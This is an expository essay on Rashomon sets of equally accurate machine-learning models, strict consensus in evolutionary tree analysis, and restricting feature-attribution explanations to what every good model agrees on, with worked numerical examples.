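# Rashomon sets and strict consensus: what equally accurate models agree on, and what that shows about one trained model

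## What a set of equally accurate models is and why it exists

A predictive model is a rule that turns a description of a case into a prediction, such as a scan into a diagnosis or a credit history into a probability of default. In machine learning, an algorithm finds the rule by searching a family of possible rules, the model class, for one that does well on past cases with known outcomes, the training data. The class might be all decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) up to five questions deep, or all settings of the weights in a neural network of one fixed design. A rule does well if it has a low loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the outcomes. The simplest loss for a model that sorts cases into categories is the share it gets wrong. A flexible model can memorise its training data, so developers usually keep some cases out of training, the held-out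 data, and score the finished model on those.

Training returns one model from a class, but the class very often contains many others with practically the same loss, and some of them work quite differently. Together, all these models form the Rashomon set.

### Breiman's account

The name "Rashomon set" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people testify about the same violent incident, reporting the same facts but telling very different stories. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in his paper *Statistical Modeling* (2001) to describe how a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. He thought his colleagues were ignoring this.

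Breiman's main example was linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of variables. In it, an analyst has 30 candidate variables and wants the best equation that uses only five. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and analysts usually keep the one with the lowest error. But many other picks generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. An analyst who used the best equation to decide which variables matter would have reached a different conclusion using the second best.

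Breiman found the same thing with decision trees and neural networks. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima (points where no small change of the weights lowers the loss) with about equal test error.

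Breiman criticized the habit of fitting one equation, checking that it fits, and then reading it as a description of nature. Two statisticians' models could each pass the standard checks and still lead to different conclusions, because conclusions from a fitted model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder had already told statisticians to expect several almost equally good models.

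Models of different types can also be about equally accurate while relying on different variables. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model to predict loan defaults from 23 features of people's credit records. Test accuracy ranged from about 70% to 74%. They then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) by 18%, and that of logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) by 2%. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit people had drawn raised the loss of the trees by 3% and that of the regression by 23%.

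### The definition, and what fixes membership

Write $F$ for the model class, $L(f)$ for the loss of a model $f$, and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, the extra loss a model may have and still count as equally good. The Rashomon set is then

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the model in $F$ with the lowest loss. If the best tree in a class errs on 30% of cases and the tolerance is 0.01, every tree in the class that errs on at most 31% is a member. A tolerance of zero admits only exact ties. Raising it can add members and never removes any.

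So whether a model belongs to the set depends on the model class, the tolerance, and the data used to compute the loss. The analyst chooses all three, and each choice can change what the members have in common.

The set of equally accurate models depends on the class of models considered. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows this class to be narrow, such as trees of a given depth, or a mixture of several types of model. A statement like "every good model uses this variable" may hold among shallow trees and fail once deeper ones are included. Some definitions also penalize complexity. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a model's loss plus a complexity penalty must be within ε of the best value, so an accurate but complex model can fall outside the set. In *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of 80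 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi object that most definitions fix one class and one cleaned-up data set and then judge models by loss alone, although developers make consequential choices about all of these. They propose comparing models two at a time, on any list of measures, and putting both in the same set if they are close on every measure. This is more general, but two models that are each close to a third may not be close to each other. If A and C are each within 1% of B, they may be nearly 2% apart, which makes it unclear which models form the set. The older definition avoids this problem by comparing every model with the same benchmark.

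The tolerance is usually set by convention. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set* gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) uses a proportional tolerance, where a member's loss may be at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the lowest loss, so the allowance is small when the best model is very good. The basic definition in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) instead admits every model with a loss below a fixed number, regardless of the lowest loss, so the set may be empty.

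A more principled option is to set the tolerance with a statistical test. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image data and network design. Within a combination, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The team set the tolerance as the largest gap in accuracy from the best network at which a standard test, at the 5% level, could not reject the hypothesis that the true error rates were equal. Of the 1,000 networks, all but two fell within this tolerance, even though accuracies within one breast-ultrasound group differed by up to 16%. With few test cases the tolerance is wide, and it may allow a much larger loss of accuracy than a hospital would accept.

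The last choice is which data to compute the loss on. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* uses the training set, which lets an algorithm search the whole class for members of the set, but some models then get in by memorising the training data. People usually care about the population loss, the average over all the cases that the same process could produce, which nobody can compute. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) therefore recommends estimating it on data that the models did not train on. Held-out scores are noisy too. Among Lockfisch and colleagues' networks, the score on one held-out set was a poor guide to the score on another.

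(The phrase "empirical Rashomon set" is a trap here. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* it means every model in the class with near-best training loss. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use it for the near-best models among those they actually trained, which is a far smaller collection.)

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, replace the best model with a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. They do this partly because the model with the lowest population loss is unknown. A reference model from the same class cannot have a lower loss than the best one, so the new cut-off is at least as lenient and the new set contains the old one. Anything true of every model in the new set is therefore also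 true of every model in the old one.

They also work out how to get from a sample to the population. A model with a good population loss may have had bad luck in the sample, so the sample version needs a larger tolerance to catch it. The required tolerance is

$$\varepsilon + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $B$ is the most by which a model's loss can differ from the reference model's on any single case, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the resulting bound fails. For a right-or-wrong loss ($B = 1$), 10,000 cases and a 5% risk, the added amount is nearly 0.03, which is three times a typical tolerance of 0.01. With a million cases it is about 0.003. Fisher and colleagues themselves call the resulting intervals impractically wide, and use the formula mainly to show that the sample version homes in on the right thing.

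### Why there are many good models

*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives the textbook case of two predictors with a correlation of about 0.99. Suppose they are the lengths of people's left and right legs, and the task is to predict height. One model puts all its weight on the left leg, another puts it all on the right, and a third splits it evenly. All three give nearly the same prediction for nearly everybody. So does a model with a large weight on the left leg and a modest negative weight on the right, as long as the weights add up to about the same total. Changing a few data points can shift the best-fitting weight from one leg to the other with hardly any effect on the error. Because the good models agree on the total weight but not on how it is split, a cautious analyst would report only the total.

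Parikh sorts the causes of such multiplicity into statistical, structural and procedural ones. The sorting is useful because each calls for a different remedy.

Statistical causes are small samples and noise. In a sample of $n$ cases, a model's measured loss can stray from its population loss by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ measures how flexible the class is. Models whose true losses differ by less than this are indistinguishable, and it takes four times the data to halve the gap. Noise, meaning that identical descriptions can have different outcomes, blurs the comparison further. Rudin's contrast is between problems like predicting ozone levels, where even a very good model will often be wrong, and recognising a chair in a photograph, where the chair is either there or it isn't. (Noise also tends to enlarge the set by a less direct route, through the simpler model classes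 that it pushes analysts to use.)

Unlimited data would remove the uncertainty over which model is best, but it would not necessarily shrink the set to one model. Parikh writes that this sort of multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data, which is right only about that uncertainty. With enough people in the sample, those whose legs differ noticeably would settle the best split. But in Fisher and colleagues' formula, only the added term goes to zero, and ε does not change. If the left-leg model is within 0.01 of the best in the population, it stays in the set at that tolerance however much data is collected, and only a tighter tolerance would remove it.

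Structural causes remain however much data of the same kind is collected. One is non-convexity, which means that the loss, plotted over all settings of the weights, has many valleys instead of a single bowl. Some of these valleys are harmless duplicates. Reordering the ten neurons in one layer of a network, along with their connections, gives over 3.6 million settings of the weights that all compute the same function. Other valleys contain different functions. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes models that fit held-out data equally well while processing it in substantially different ways. Parikh cites experiments in which such models diverged once the data changed. This is called underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine how a model behaves on other kinds of data. In the example of the legs, a patient might have a cast on the left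 leg that makes it measure too long. Only the left-leg model would get that patient wrong, and no test on healthy people could have revealed this difference between the models.

The other structural cause is unobserved variables, which can leave rival models exactly tied. Suppose that X and Z are correlated, but not among cases with the same Y. X may affect Y, which affects Z, or Y may affect both X and Z. The two accounts fit the observations equally well, but changing X would alter Z only under the first. Recording more cases would not settle which is right, but an experiment would. Econometricians call this partial identification, and Parikh treats it as a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero and unlimited data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) applies the same idea to a missing variable. Each value of that variable has its own best model, and a Rashomon set with a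 large enough tolerance contains all of them. The analyst has to assume how large that tolerance must be, because nobody measured the variable.

Procedural causes come from how the modeller works. A trained network depends on its starting weights, the order of the data and when someone stops the run, and common methods for growing decision trees choose one question at a time without looking ahead. Apicella and colleagues varied such causes one at a time, training 100 networks for each. On recordings of spoken letters, test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, and about 1 point when only dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, varied. On two image datasets, the spread was almost the same whichever cause they varied.

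Restrictions on the model class can also lead to different models that are equally accurate. The lasso, a form of regression that pushes weights towards zero, tends to keep only one of two correlated variables. If the two are measurements of the left and right legs, a slightly different sample of people can change which one it keeps. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers make some of these choices on purpose, some by convention, and some, like the random seed, for no reason at all.

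The categories overlap, as Parikh admits. For example, Breiman's 32 minima exist because of the shape of the loss, but which one a run reached depended on its starting weights.

### The world and the deployed model

Developers usually deploy one model from the set, and a random number may determine which one a hospital gets. Lockfisch and colleagues found that even the network whose training settings they had tuned was no better than the others.

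Fisher and colleagues hoped to use the whole set to learn about both the process that generated the data and COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. Even if no model in the class describes the data-generating process correctly, some good model may rely on a given variable as much as the process does. If so, the range of reliance across all the good models includes the true value. Outsiders could not inspect COMPAS's formula. Fisher and colleagues assumed that at least one model in their class predicted COMPAS scores well and relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did. Under that assumption, the range also includes COMPAS's reliance on race and sex.

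One might use a set of equally accurate models to draw conclusions about the world, or about the single model that someone chose to deploy. Each inference needs its own justification, and either can fail while the other holds. All good predictors of height might use leg length even if leg length doesn't cause height. And a deployed model puts a specific weight on the left leg, even if other equally accurate models weight it differently.

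## Strict consensus in the study of evolutionary trees

By 1972, almost thirty years before Breiman's paper, biologists were working on how to summarise rival evolutionary trees. An evolutionary tree is a branching diagram of descent, with species at the tips and an inferred ancestor at each fork. It has little in common with a decision tree except the shape. Biologists did not observe the branching, so they infer it from traits, such as the form of a bone or the letter at one position in a gene. The same traits often fit many trees equally well. Biologists then commonly report how many trees tied and print their strict consensus, a tree containing only the groups found in all of them.

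### Why trees tie

Parsimony is the rule of preferring the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes. To score a tree, a biologist counts, for each trait, the fewest changes along the branches that could produce the pattern seen at the tips. *Parsimony via consensus* (2008) defines a trait's parsimony score this way. The sum of these scores is the tree's length, so the rule prefers the shortest tree.

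This example has five species, A to E, and four traits that their common ancestor lacked. In the usual notation, each pair of brackets encloses a group, which consists of all the descendants of one ancestor.

| Trait | Species that have it | Changes on ((A,B),(C,(D,E))) | Changes on (((A,B),C),(D,E)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | D, E | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | C, D, E | 1 | 2 |
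| Length | | 5 | 5 |

On the first tree, C belongs with D and E, so trait 3 must have arisen twice, once in the ancestor of A and B and once in C. On the second tree, trait 4 must have arisen twice instead. No tree can contain both the group ABC and the group CDE, so at least one of these traits has to change twice, and the minimum is five changes. Only these two of the 105 possible trees for five species have that minimum.

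Here the tie comes from conflict between traits. Simmons and Goloboff (2014), in *Dubious resolution and support from published sparse supermatrices*, name two other causes, too few informative traits and missing data. Missing data is a big problem in large data sets compiled from published gene sequences, because different laboratories sequenced different genes in different species. In the ten published compilations they re-analysed, between 67% and 98% of the entries were missing or inapplicable. Fossil data sets also have gaps, because fossils are often incompletely preserved. *Early evolutionary history of the seed* (2026) covers 79 extinct kinds of seed and 89 traits, with about a quarter of the entries unknown or inapplicable, and reports 18 tied trees.

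### Consensus and compromise

*A Classification of Consensus Methods for Phylogenetics* (Bryant, 2003) defines the strict consensus of a collection of rooted trees as the tree with exactly the groups that appear in all of them. The two trees above share the groups AB and DE. (They also share the group of all five species and each species on its own, but every tree of these species does.) They place C differently, so their strict consensus is ((A,B),C,(D,E)), a three-way fork that leaves the position of C unresolved.

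*Seeing the trees for the network* credits this method to Sokal and Rohlf, and the majority consensus to Margush and McMorris, both in 1981. The majority consensus keeps every group that appears in more than half of the trees, so it contains all the groups of the strict consensus and often more. Bryant gives an example with three trees for four species: ((a,(b,c)),d), (((a,b),c),d) and (((a,b),d),c). No group appears in all three, so the strict consensus is completely unresolved. But ab and abc each appear in two trees, so the majority consensus is the fully resolved tree (((a,b),c),d). Only one of the three trees has both groups, but a reader who saw just the majority consensus might easily suppose that most of the trees looked like it.

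Nixon and Carpenter (1996), in *On Consensus, Collapsibility, and Clade Concordance*, reserved "consensus" for a tree whose groups all appear in every original tree, and called a tree a "compromise" if it may contain groups that some of the originals lack. By that standard, the majority consensus tree is a compromise, and so is the tree produced by the oldest consensus method, which Edward Adams published in 1972. Adams's method preserves the nesting that the original trees share, but as Bryant shows, it can produce a group that none of the original trees contains.

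The distinction matters in practice. According to *A new fast method for inferring multiple consensus trees using k-medoids*, evolutionary biologists most often use a compromise, the extended majority consensus, because it usually has fewer unresolved forks. This method starts with the majority groups, then adds less common ones, most frequent first, as long as they are compatible with those already included. Bryant points out that two incompatible groups can be equally frequent, in which case the program has to pick one arbitrarily. In Phylip, a widely used program, the choice depended on the order of the trees in the input file.

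Majority consensus is still useful when a group's frequency among the trees estimates its probability. *Some Desiderata for Liberal Supertrees* treats strict consensus as a method for identifying unanimous agreement across a set of trees, and majority consensus as a method for summarizing the output of procedures such as Bayesian analysis, which draws trees in proportion to their probability. If 80% of those draws contain a group, the group has a probability of about 80%, given the data and the assumptions of the analysis. Tied shortest trees are not drawn in proportion to their probability, and Smith (2021), in *Using Information Theory to Detect Rogue Taxa and Improve Consensus Trees*, says that one should treat a group's frequency among them as a probability "only reluctantly".

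Sumrall, Brochu and Merck (2001) explain how such frequencies can mislead in *Global Lability, Regional Resolution, and Majority-Rule Consensus Bias* (*Paleobiology*). Suppose that a species P fits equally well beside group G or group H. With P beside G, some other species can be arranged in three equally short ways, while with P beside H only one arrangement is as short. The four tied trees form two clusters, and three of the trees put P beside G, so a majority consensus places P with G at 75%, although the traits give no reason to prefer that position. The strict consensus leaves P unresolved, which is right but doesn't show that P had only two candidate positions. For sets like this, *A new fast method* instead recommends sorting the trees into clusters and giving each cluster its own consensus.

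### A species that fits anywhere

The strict consensus has its own weakness, which a single badly known species can expose. Suppose we add a species X to the two trees for A to E, and none of its four traits is known, perhaps because X is a fossil fragment. X can join either tree on any branch without adding to the tree's length. A tree of five species has nine places to attach a sixth: the five branches that lead to single species, the three that lead to smaller groups, and the stem below the root. There are now 18 shortest trees instead of two.

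None of the groups appears in all 18 trees. In some trees X is the closest relative of A, which makes AX a group and breaks up AB. In others X is next to D and breaks up DE. Any group that includes X is missing from the trees where X is somewhere else. The strict consensus is therefore a six-way fork with no groups, even though the relationships among A, B, C, D and E are exactly as well known as before.

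(The majority consensus does better here. X breaks up AB from only two of the nine positions, so AB appears in 14 of the 18 trees, and so does DE.)

Part of the trouble is that the strict consensus records only groups. A and B form a group if they have a common ancestor with no other descendants in the tree, so whether they do depends on where X is placed, while whether A and B are closer to each other than to C does not. Bryant calls statements of the second kind rooted triples, and notes that two trees can share many of them without sharing a single group. The 18 trees here share no groups, but of the ten trios that the five original species form, there are six for which all the trees agree on which two species are closest. The other four trios combine C with one species from AB and one from DE, and were unsettled before X was added.

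In 1994, Mark Wilkinson published a remedy called the reduced consensus. It deletes X from each of the 18 finished trees and takes the strict consensus of what remains. Without X, the 18 trees reduce to the original two, and their consensus again contains AB and DE. The result has no information about X, but in this case the strict consensus of the full trees had none either.

Wilkinson and Thorley (2001) proposed a measure of efficiency that compares the information in a consensus tree with the information in the set of trees it summarises. One can measure both in bits by dividing the number of possible trees by the number not ruled out and taking the base-2 logarithm. With five species, the set leaves 2 of the 105 possible trees and so carries $\log_2(105/2) \approx 5.7$ bits. The strict consensus leaves three, because C could also be the outsider to all the rest, and carries $\log_2(105/3)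 \approx 5.1$ bits, so its efficiency is about 0.9. Adding X multiplies both the number of possible trees and the number of tied trees by nine, to 945 and 18. The set still carries $\log_2(945/18) \approx 5.7$ bits, because what the traits determine has not changed, but the strict consensus now rules out nothing and its efficiency falls to zero.

Species like X are common, and biologists call them rogues or wildcards. *A New Clevosaurid from the Triassic (Carnian) of Brazil*, a study of early relatives of the tuatara, first found 907 shortest trees, and large parts of their consensus were unresolved. Removing three rogues and rerunning the analysis on the remaining 40 species gave eight shortest trees.

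Nilpanapan, Manitkoon and colleagues (2026), in *A new mamenchisaurid sauropod from the Lower Phu Kradung Formation*, describe a long-necked dinosaur from Thailand using one vertebra. They could score it for 10 of the 449 traits in their data set. Their strict consensus was poorly resolved, and the new dinosaur was one of eight wildcards they identified, so they presented reduced and majority consensus trees instead. Yet every tied tree they kept places the dinosaur in the same family, the mamenchisaurids. Tied trees can therefore disagree about a species' nearest relative but agree on a larger group that it belongs to.

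*Phylogenetic relationships of Neogene hamsters (Mammalia, Rodentia, Cricetinae)* reports that some biologists object to deleting a rogue species and rerunning the analysis, as in the tuatara study, because this discards information that might matter. A rogue with a few known traits can still help to settle how other species are related. Wilkinson's method keeps the rogue in the analysis and leaves it out of the summary afterwards.

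To avoid deleting species just to make the tree look tidy, Smith removes a species only if the consensus gains more information about the others than it loses about that one. He tested the method on 400 simulated data sets with known true trees, using repeated analyses of resampled data and majority consensus trees. Removing the rogues it identified brought the consensus closer to the true tree, while removing the same number of species at random did not. Valdez Cabrera, Willis and Taeb (2025), in *Consensus Tree Estimation with False Discovery Rate Control via Partially Ordered Sets*, also let the summary omit species whose position is uncertain, and add a statistical guarantee on the share of its features that are false. They know of no general guarantee of this kind for the strict or majority consensus when samples are limited in size.

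But rogues don't explain every empty consensus. One of Simmons and Goloboff's data sets covers 950 plants of the order Saxifragales, and its strict consensus contains no groups. The stonecrop *Sedum humifusum* could move to 674 positions in one of the shortest trees, and nine other species could each move to more than 100. When Simmons and Goloboff split the plants into six parts and analysed each separately, two of the parts, with 365 and 243 species, were still completely unresolved, because the gaps in the data were too widespread to fix by deleting a few plants.

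### "Against consensus"

Barrett, Donoghue and Sober (1991), in *Against consensus*, made a more basic objection, which is that the strict consensus may not itself be a best tree. In the example of A to E, if the three-way fork in ((A,B),C,(D,E)) is a real event, in which one ancestor gave rise to three lineages at once, then traits 3 and 4 must both change twice. The tree then needs six changes, one more than either of the trees it summarises. The same thing happens on a larger scale in Ganser and Agatha (2019), *Redescription of Antetintinnidium mucicola*, a study of single-celled plankton. Their analysis produced 54,510 shortest trees of length 186, but the strict consensus of these has length 200. A biologist who picks trees by parsimony would prefer any of the 54,510 to the consensus.

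Barrett and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether people who have two data sets, such as bones and genes, should pool them or build a tree from each and combine the trees. Bryant replies that this depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find the shortest tree for all the data, a strict consensus is unsuitable, and collecting several short or nearly short trees from each data set and combining them with a method designed to minimise length would be better. If the aim is to show where the data sets agree and conflict, a standard consensus does that well. Bryant thinks most of the trouble came from people treating consensus trees as new inferences about evolution, although the methods mostly came from the mathematics of trees rather than a theory of inference.

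This seems right, and it answers most of the objection. Biologists distinguish a hard fork, where several lineages split at once, from a soft one, where the order of splitting is unknown. The length of 200 is correct only if the forks are hard. In a strict consensus they are soft, so the diagram is a list of shared groups, not another candidate for the history of plankton. The objection still holds against anyone who uses a consensus tree as if it were a single well-supported history, for example to work out when a trait evolved.

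### Trees that the search missed

For 20 species there are about $8 \times 10^{21}$ possible rooted trees, so programs cannot check them all. They start from a rough tree, rearrange it, keep any improvement, and repeat this from many starting points. This search may miss some of the shortest trees.

This makes the strict consensus too detailed, because each further tree can only remove groups from it. If a search had found only the first of the two trees for A to E, its consensus would have included CDE, which the second tree contradicts. *Making Mosquito Taxonomy Useful* reports searches that had collected 4,000 tied trees and were still finding more when they were stopped. It argues that one does not need all of them, because once the searches have covered the different regions where short trees occur, most of the remaining trees are minor variants that don't change the consensus. That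 is true, but the authors could only judge it likely that they had covered those regions.

Simmons and Goloboff used ten data sets to measure how much a weak search can overstate the number of groups the data support. The researchers who compiled the sets had relied mostly or entirely on RAxML, a program that returns one fully resolved tree. Simmons and Goloboff ran long parsimony searches that kept up to 500,000 tied trees per run, then took the strict consensus of those trees. It had 7.6% fewer groups than a fully resolved tree for one set of primates, 43% fewer for a set of sedges, and 100% fewer for the Saxifragales.

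RAxML does not use parsimony. It looks for the tree under which the observed gene sequences are most probable, and its defenders had argued that exact ties are rare by that measure. So some of the difference could be due to the criterion rather than the search. Simmons and Goloboff answer this with two results. First, they ran a quick parsimony search that kept a single tree, and for the Saxifragales it returned 947 groups where the thorough search, by the same criterion, left none. Second, in a test based on RAxML's own criterion, an average of 43 branches per RAxML tree had zero support. That is good evidence that a fully resolved tree can contain unsupported groups, although it doesn't show that every group missing from the parsimony consensus is unsupported.

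More searching only removes groups from the consensus unless it finds a shorter tree. In that case, all the trees collected so far are no longer the best and are discarded, and the consensus of the new set might have more groups than the old one. This is a real possibility for the Saxifragales. Only one of the ten final runs reached the shortest known length, and Simmons and Goloboff accept that even shorter trees may exist.

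An unfinished search also makes the count unreliable. Nilpanapan and colleagues report 500,000 shortest trees for their dinosaurs, which is exactly the number they had told the program to store.

### What unanimity is worth

Even a complete strict consensus depends on how close to the best a tree must be to be included. Biologists usually admit only exact ties, a tolerance of zero in the terms of the previous section. To check how much this choice matters, they use a group's Bremer support, the number of extra changes one has to permit before some tree lacks the group. For AB it is 1, since ((A,(B,C)),(D,E)) needs six changes, one more than the minimum. DE also has a Bremer support of 1, so with a tolerance of one change the consensus of the five species is empty. In the study of fossil seeds, the strict consensus of the 18 trees looks well resolved, but most of its groups have a Bremer support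 of 1, and the paper warns readers not to be misled by the appearance.

The shortest trees can also all share the same error. *Toward a Comprehensive Anatomical Matrix for Crown Birds* (2025) includes an analysis of shoulder and wing bones that yielded just six shortest trees. Ornithologists universally accept that the deepest split among living birds separates ostriches and their relatives from the rest. In the strict consensus of the six trees, the deepest split instead separates a mix of mostly aquatic birds, including flamingos, ducks and ospreys, from the rest. Fourteen other features of the consensus do match the accepted tree, but we can't tell which features those are from the six trees' agreement alone.

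Bryant mentions the argument that agreement between trees is trustworthy because trees from independent sources are unlikely to share a group by chance. With 20 species, a tree picked at random has a 1 in 37 chance of containing any given pair as a group, and the chance is far lower for most larger groups. So if trees from two different genes contain the same group, that is evidence for it. The six bird trees, however, came from the same bones by the same criterion, so any misleading resemblance in the bones would have affected all of them. Their agreement shows which groups parsimony supports given those bones, but how well it reflects the birds' actual evolution depends on how well the bones do.

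A strict consensus of trained models, like one of trees, requires a set of members, a tolerance, and a list of statements to check against each member. Groups are the natural statements to check for trees, yet even there, switching from groups to trios turned an empty consensus into a useful one. Trained models have no such default. An analyst might ask whether all of them give a certain patient the same diagnosis, or whether all of them rely on a certain variable, and the answers may differ as much as they did for the 18 trees. The tolerance is also harder to set, because losses measured on a finite sample are noisy and near-ties matter as much as exact ones. A handful of trained networks can overstate agreement, just as a short search for trees does, and differences irrelevant to the question can multiply the number of models, as X did the number of trees.

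## Stating only what every good model agrees on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) apply strict consensus to feature attributions, numbers that measure how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They assert a statement about attributions only if it is true of every model in the Rashomon set.

### The statements and how to check them

Laberge's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment* (2024), describes the method in detail. Suppose the models predict house prices. A model's gap for a house is its prediction for that house minus its average prediction over a comparison group, usually all the houses in the training data. An attribution method divides this gap among the features. SHAP, the most popular attribution method, credits each feature with an average of how much the prediction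 changes when that feature is added to different combinations of the others.

An analyst first checks whether all the good models agree on the sign of the gap. If one prices the house above the average and another below, there is no point in asking why the house is expensive, and the analyst stops. If they all agree, the analyst looks for features whose attribution has the same sign in every model. Among those, the analyst then looks for pairs in which one feature's attribution is at least as large in absolute value as the other's in every model.

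A Rashomon set often has infinitely many members, so an analyst can't check them one by one. The analyst can instead use optimisation to find an attribution's minimum over the set. If the minimum is positive, the attribution is positive in every model. To check that the garage never matters more than the basement, the analyst maximises the size of the garage's attribution minus the size of the basement's, and checks that the maximum is not above zero. Settling the signs first makes this easier, because the size of an attribution that is always negative is minus the attribution. Laberge solves these problems efficiently for additive regression, which adds up one curve per feature, for kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth functions of all the features together, and for random forests, which average many decision trees. For neural networks, an analyst usually has to train a sample of models,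 which may miss some that disagree.

Comparisons that hold in every good model are transitive. If every good model ranks the garage no higher than the basement, and the basement no higher than the quality of the materials, then every good model ranks the garage no higher than the quality of the materials. So these comparisons form a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of features are incomparable.

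Majority votes can produce a contradictory ranking. Suppose three models rank three features A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority ranking is circular. The unanimous ranking is empty because all three models don't agree on the order of any pair, but it contains no contradiction.

### Linear regression worked through

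In linear regression, one can derive the whole Rashomon set with a little algebra. Write $w$ for a model's weights and $L(w)$ for its average squared error on $n$ cases. At the best weights the slope of $L$ is zero, so the loss rises from there as a pure quadratic:

$$L(w) = L(w_{\text{best}}) + (w - w_{\text{best}})^\top A\,(w - w_{\text{best}}), \qquad A = \frac{X^\top X}{n}$$

Here $X$ is the table of inputs, with one row per case. If every input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, $A$ is just the table of correlations between them. The Rashomon set contains all the weights for which the quadratic term is at most ε, and these fill an ellipsoid centred on the best weights. (Laberge uses ε for the highest loss a member may have. Here it remains the extra loss.)

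Many quantities of interest have the form $a \cdot w$ for some fixed list of numbers $a$, including a single weight, a sum of weights and the difference between two weights. To find the extremes of $a \cdot w$, factor $A$ as $CC^\top$ and let $u = C^\top(w - w_{\text{best}})$. In terms of $u$, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $a \cdot w$ equals $a \cdot w_{\text{best}} + (C^{-1}a)\cdot u$. The last term is largest when $u$ points the same way as $C^{-1}a$ and reaches the edge of the ball. It then equals $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the length of $C^{-1}a$, and the square of that length is $a^\top A^{-1} a$. The smallest value is the mirror image, so over the whole Rashomon set

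$$a \cdot w \;\text{ ranges over }\; a \cdot w_{\text{best}} \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon \; a^\top A^{-1} a}$$

As an example, take two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, best weights of 1 and 0.5, and a tolerance of 0.05:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_{\text{best}} = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.05$$

| Quantity | Best model | $a^\top A^{-1}a$ | Range over the set | Sign settled? | Largest ε before the sign is in doubt |
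|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 1 | 5.26 | 0.49 to 1.51 | yes | 0.19 |
| $w_2$ | 0.5 | 5.26 | −0.01 to 1.01 | no | 0.0475 |
| $w_1 + w_2$ | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.27 to 1.73 | yes | 2.14 |
| $w_1 - w_2$ | 0.5 | 20 | −0.5 to 1.5 | no | 0.0125 |

The strict consensus contains the total effect, to within about 0.23, and the fact that $w_1$ is positive. It doesn't contain the sign of $w_2$ or which weight is larger. As in the example of predicting height from two legs, the data determine the total much more precisely than the difference between the weights, which has a range over four times as wide.

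The same numbers give attributions, since a feature's attribution in a linear model is its weight times the case's difference from the average on that feature. For a case one standard deviation above average on both inputs, the attributions are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and their sum is the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. All the good models agree that this prediction is above average and that the first input raised it. If the case is instead one standard deviation below average on the second input, the gap is $w_1 - w_2$. The good models disagree on its sign, so the analyst offers no explanation at all. The inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so such cases are rare and the data contain little information about them.

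### Five networks and two kinds of average

Before this work, people who had several good models usually averaged their attributions. Laberge compares the two approaches on made-up data with a known answer. Each of 1,000 cases has four inputs, and the outcome is

$$y = -8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5\,x_3$$

plus a little noise. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes nothing in this formula, and $x_4$ doesn't appear in it.

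Laberge trained five small neural networks on these data. Their typical errors on test cases ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, against a standard deviation of 4.91 in the outcome. He dropped the worst network because a statistical test showed it was significantly less accurate than the best. He then explained each of the remaining four networks' predictions for a case where all four inputs are equal. The true outcome there is about 10.4. The networks predicted between 9.05 and 10.05, so they agreed that this case was far above their average prediction over the training data, which was about −1.

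A correct explanation would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal credit, but three of the four networks gave more to $x_2$, as did both older methods. Shaikhina and colleagues' method, which averages the models first, gave attributions of 4.59 to $x_2$ and 3.98 to $x_1$. Schulz and colleagues' method, which averages the features' ranks, ranked $x_2$ first with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1. The fourth network had the second-lowest test error of the four, so there was no good reason to override its result with the majority's.

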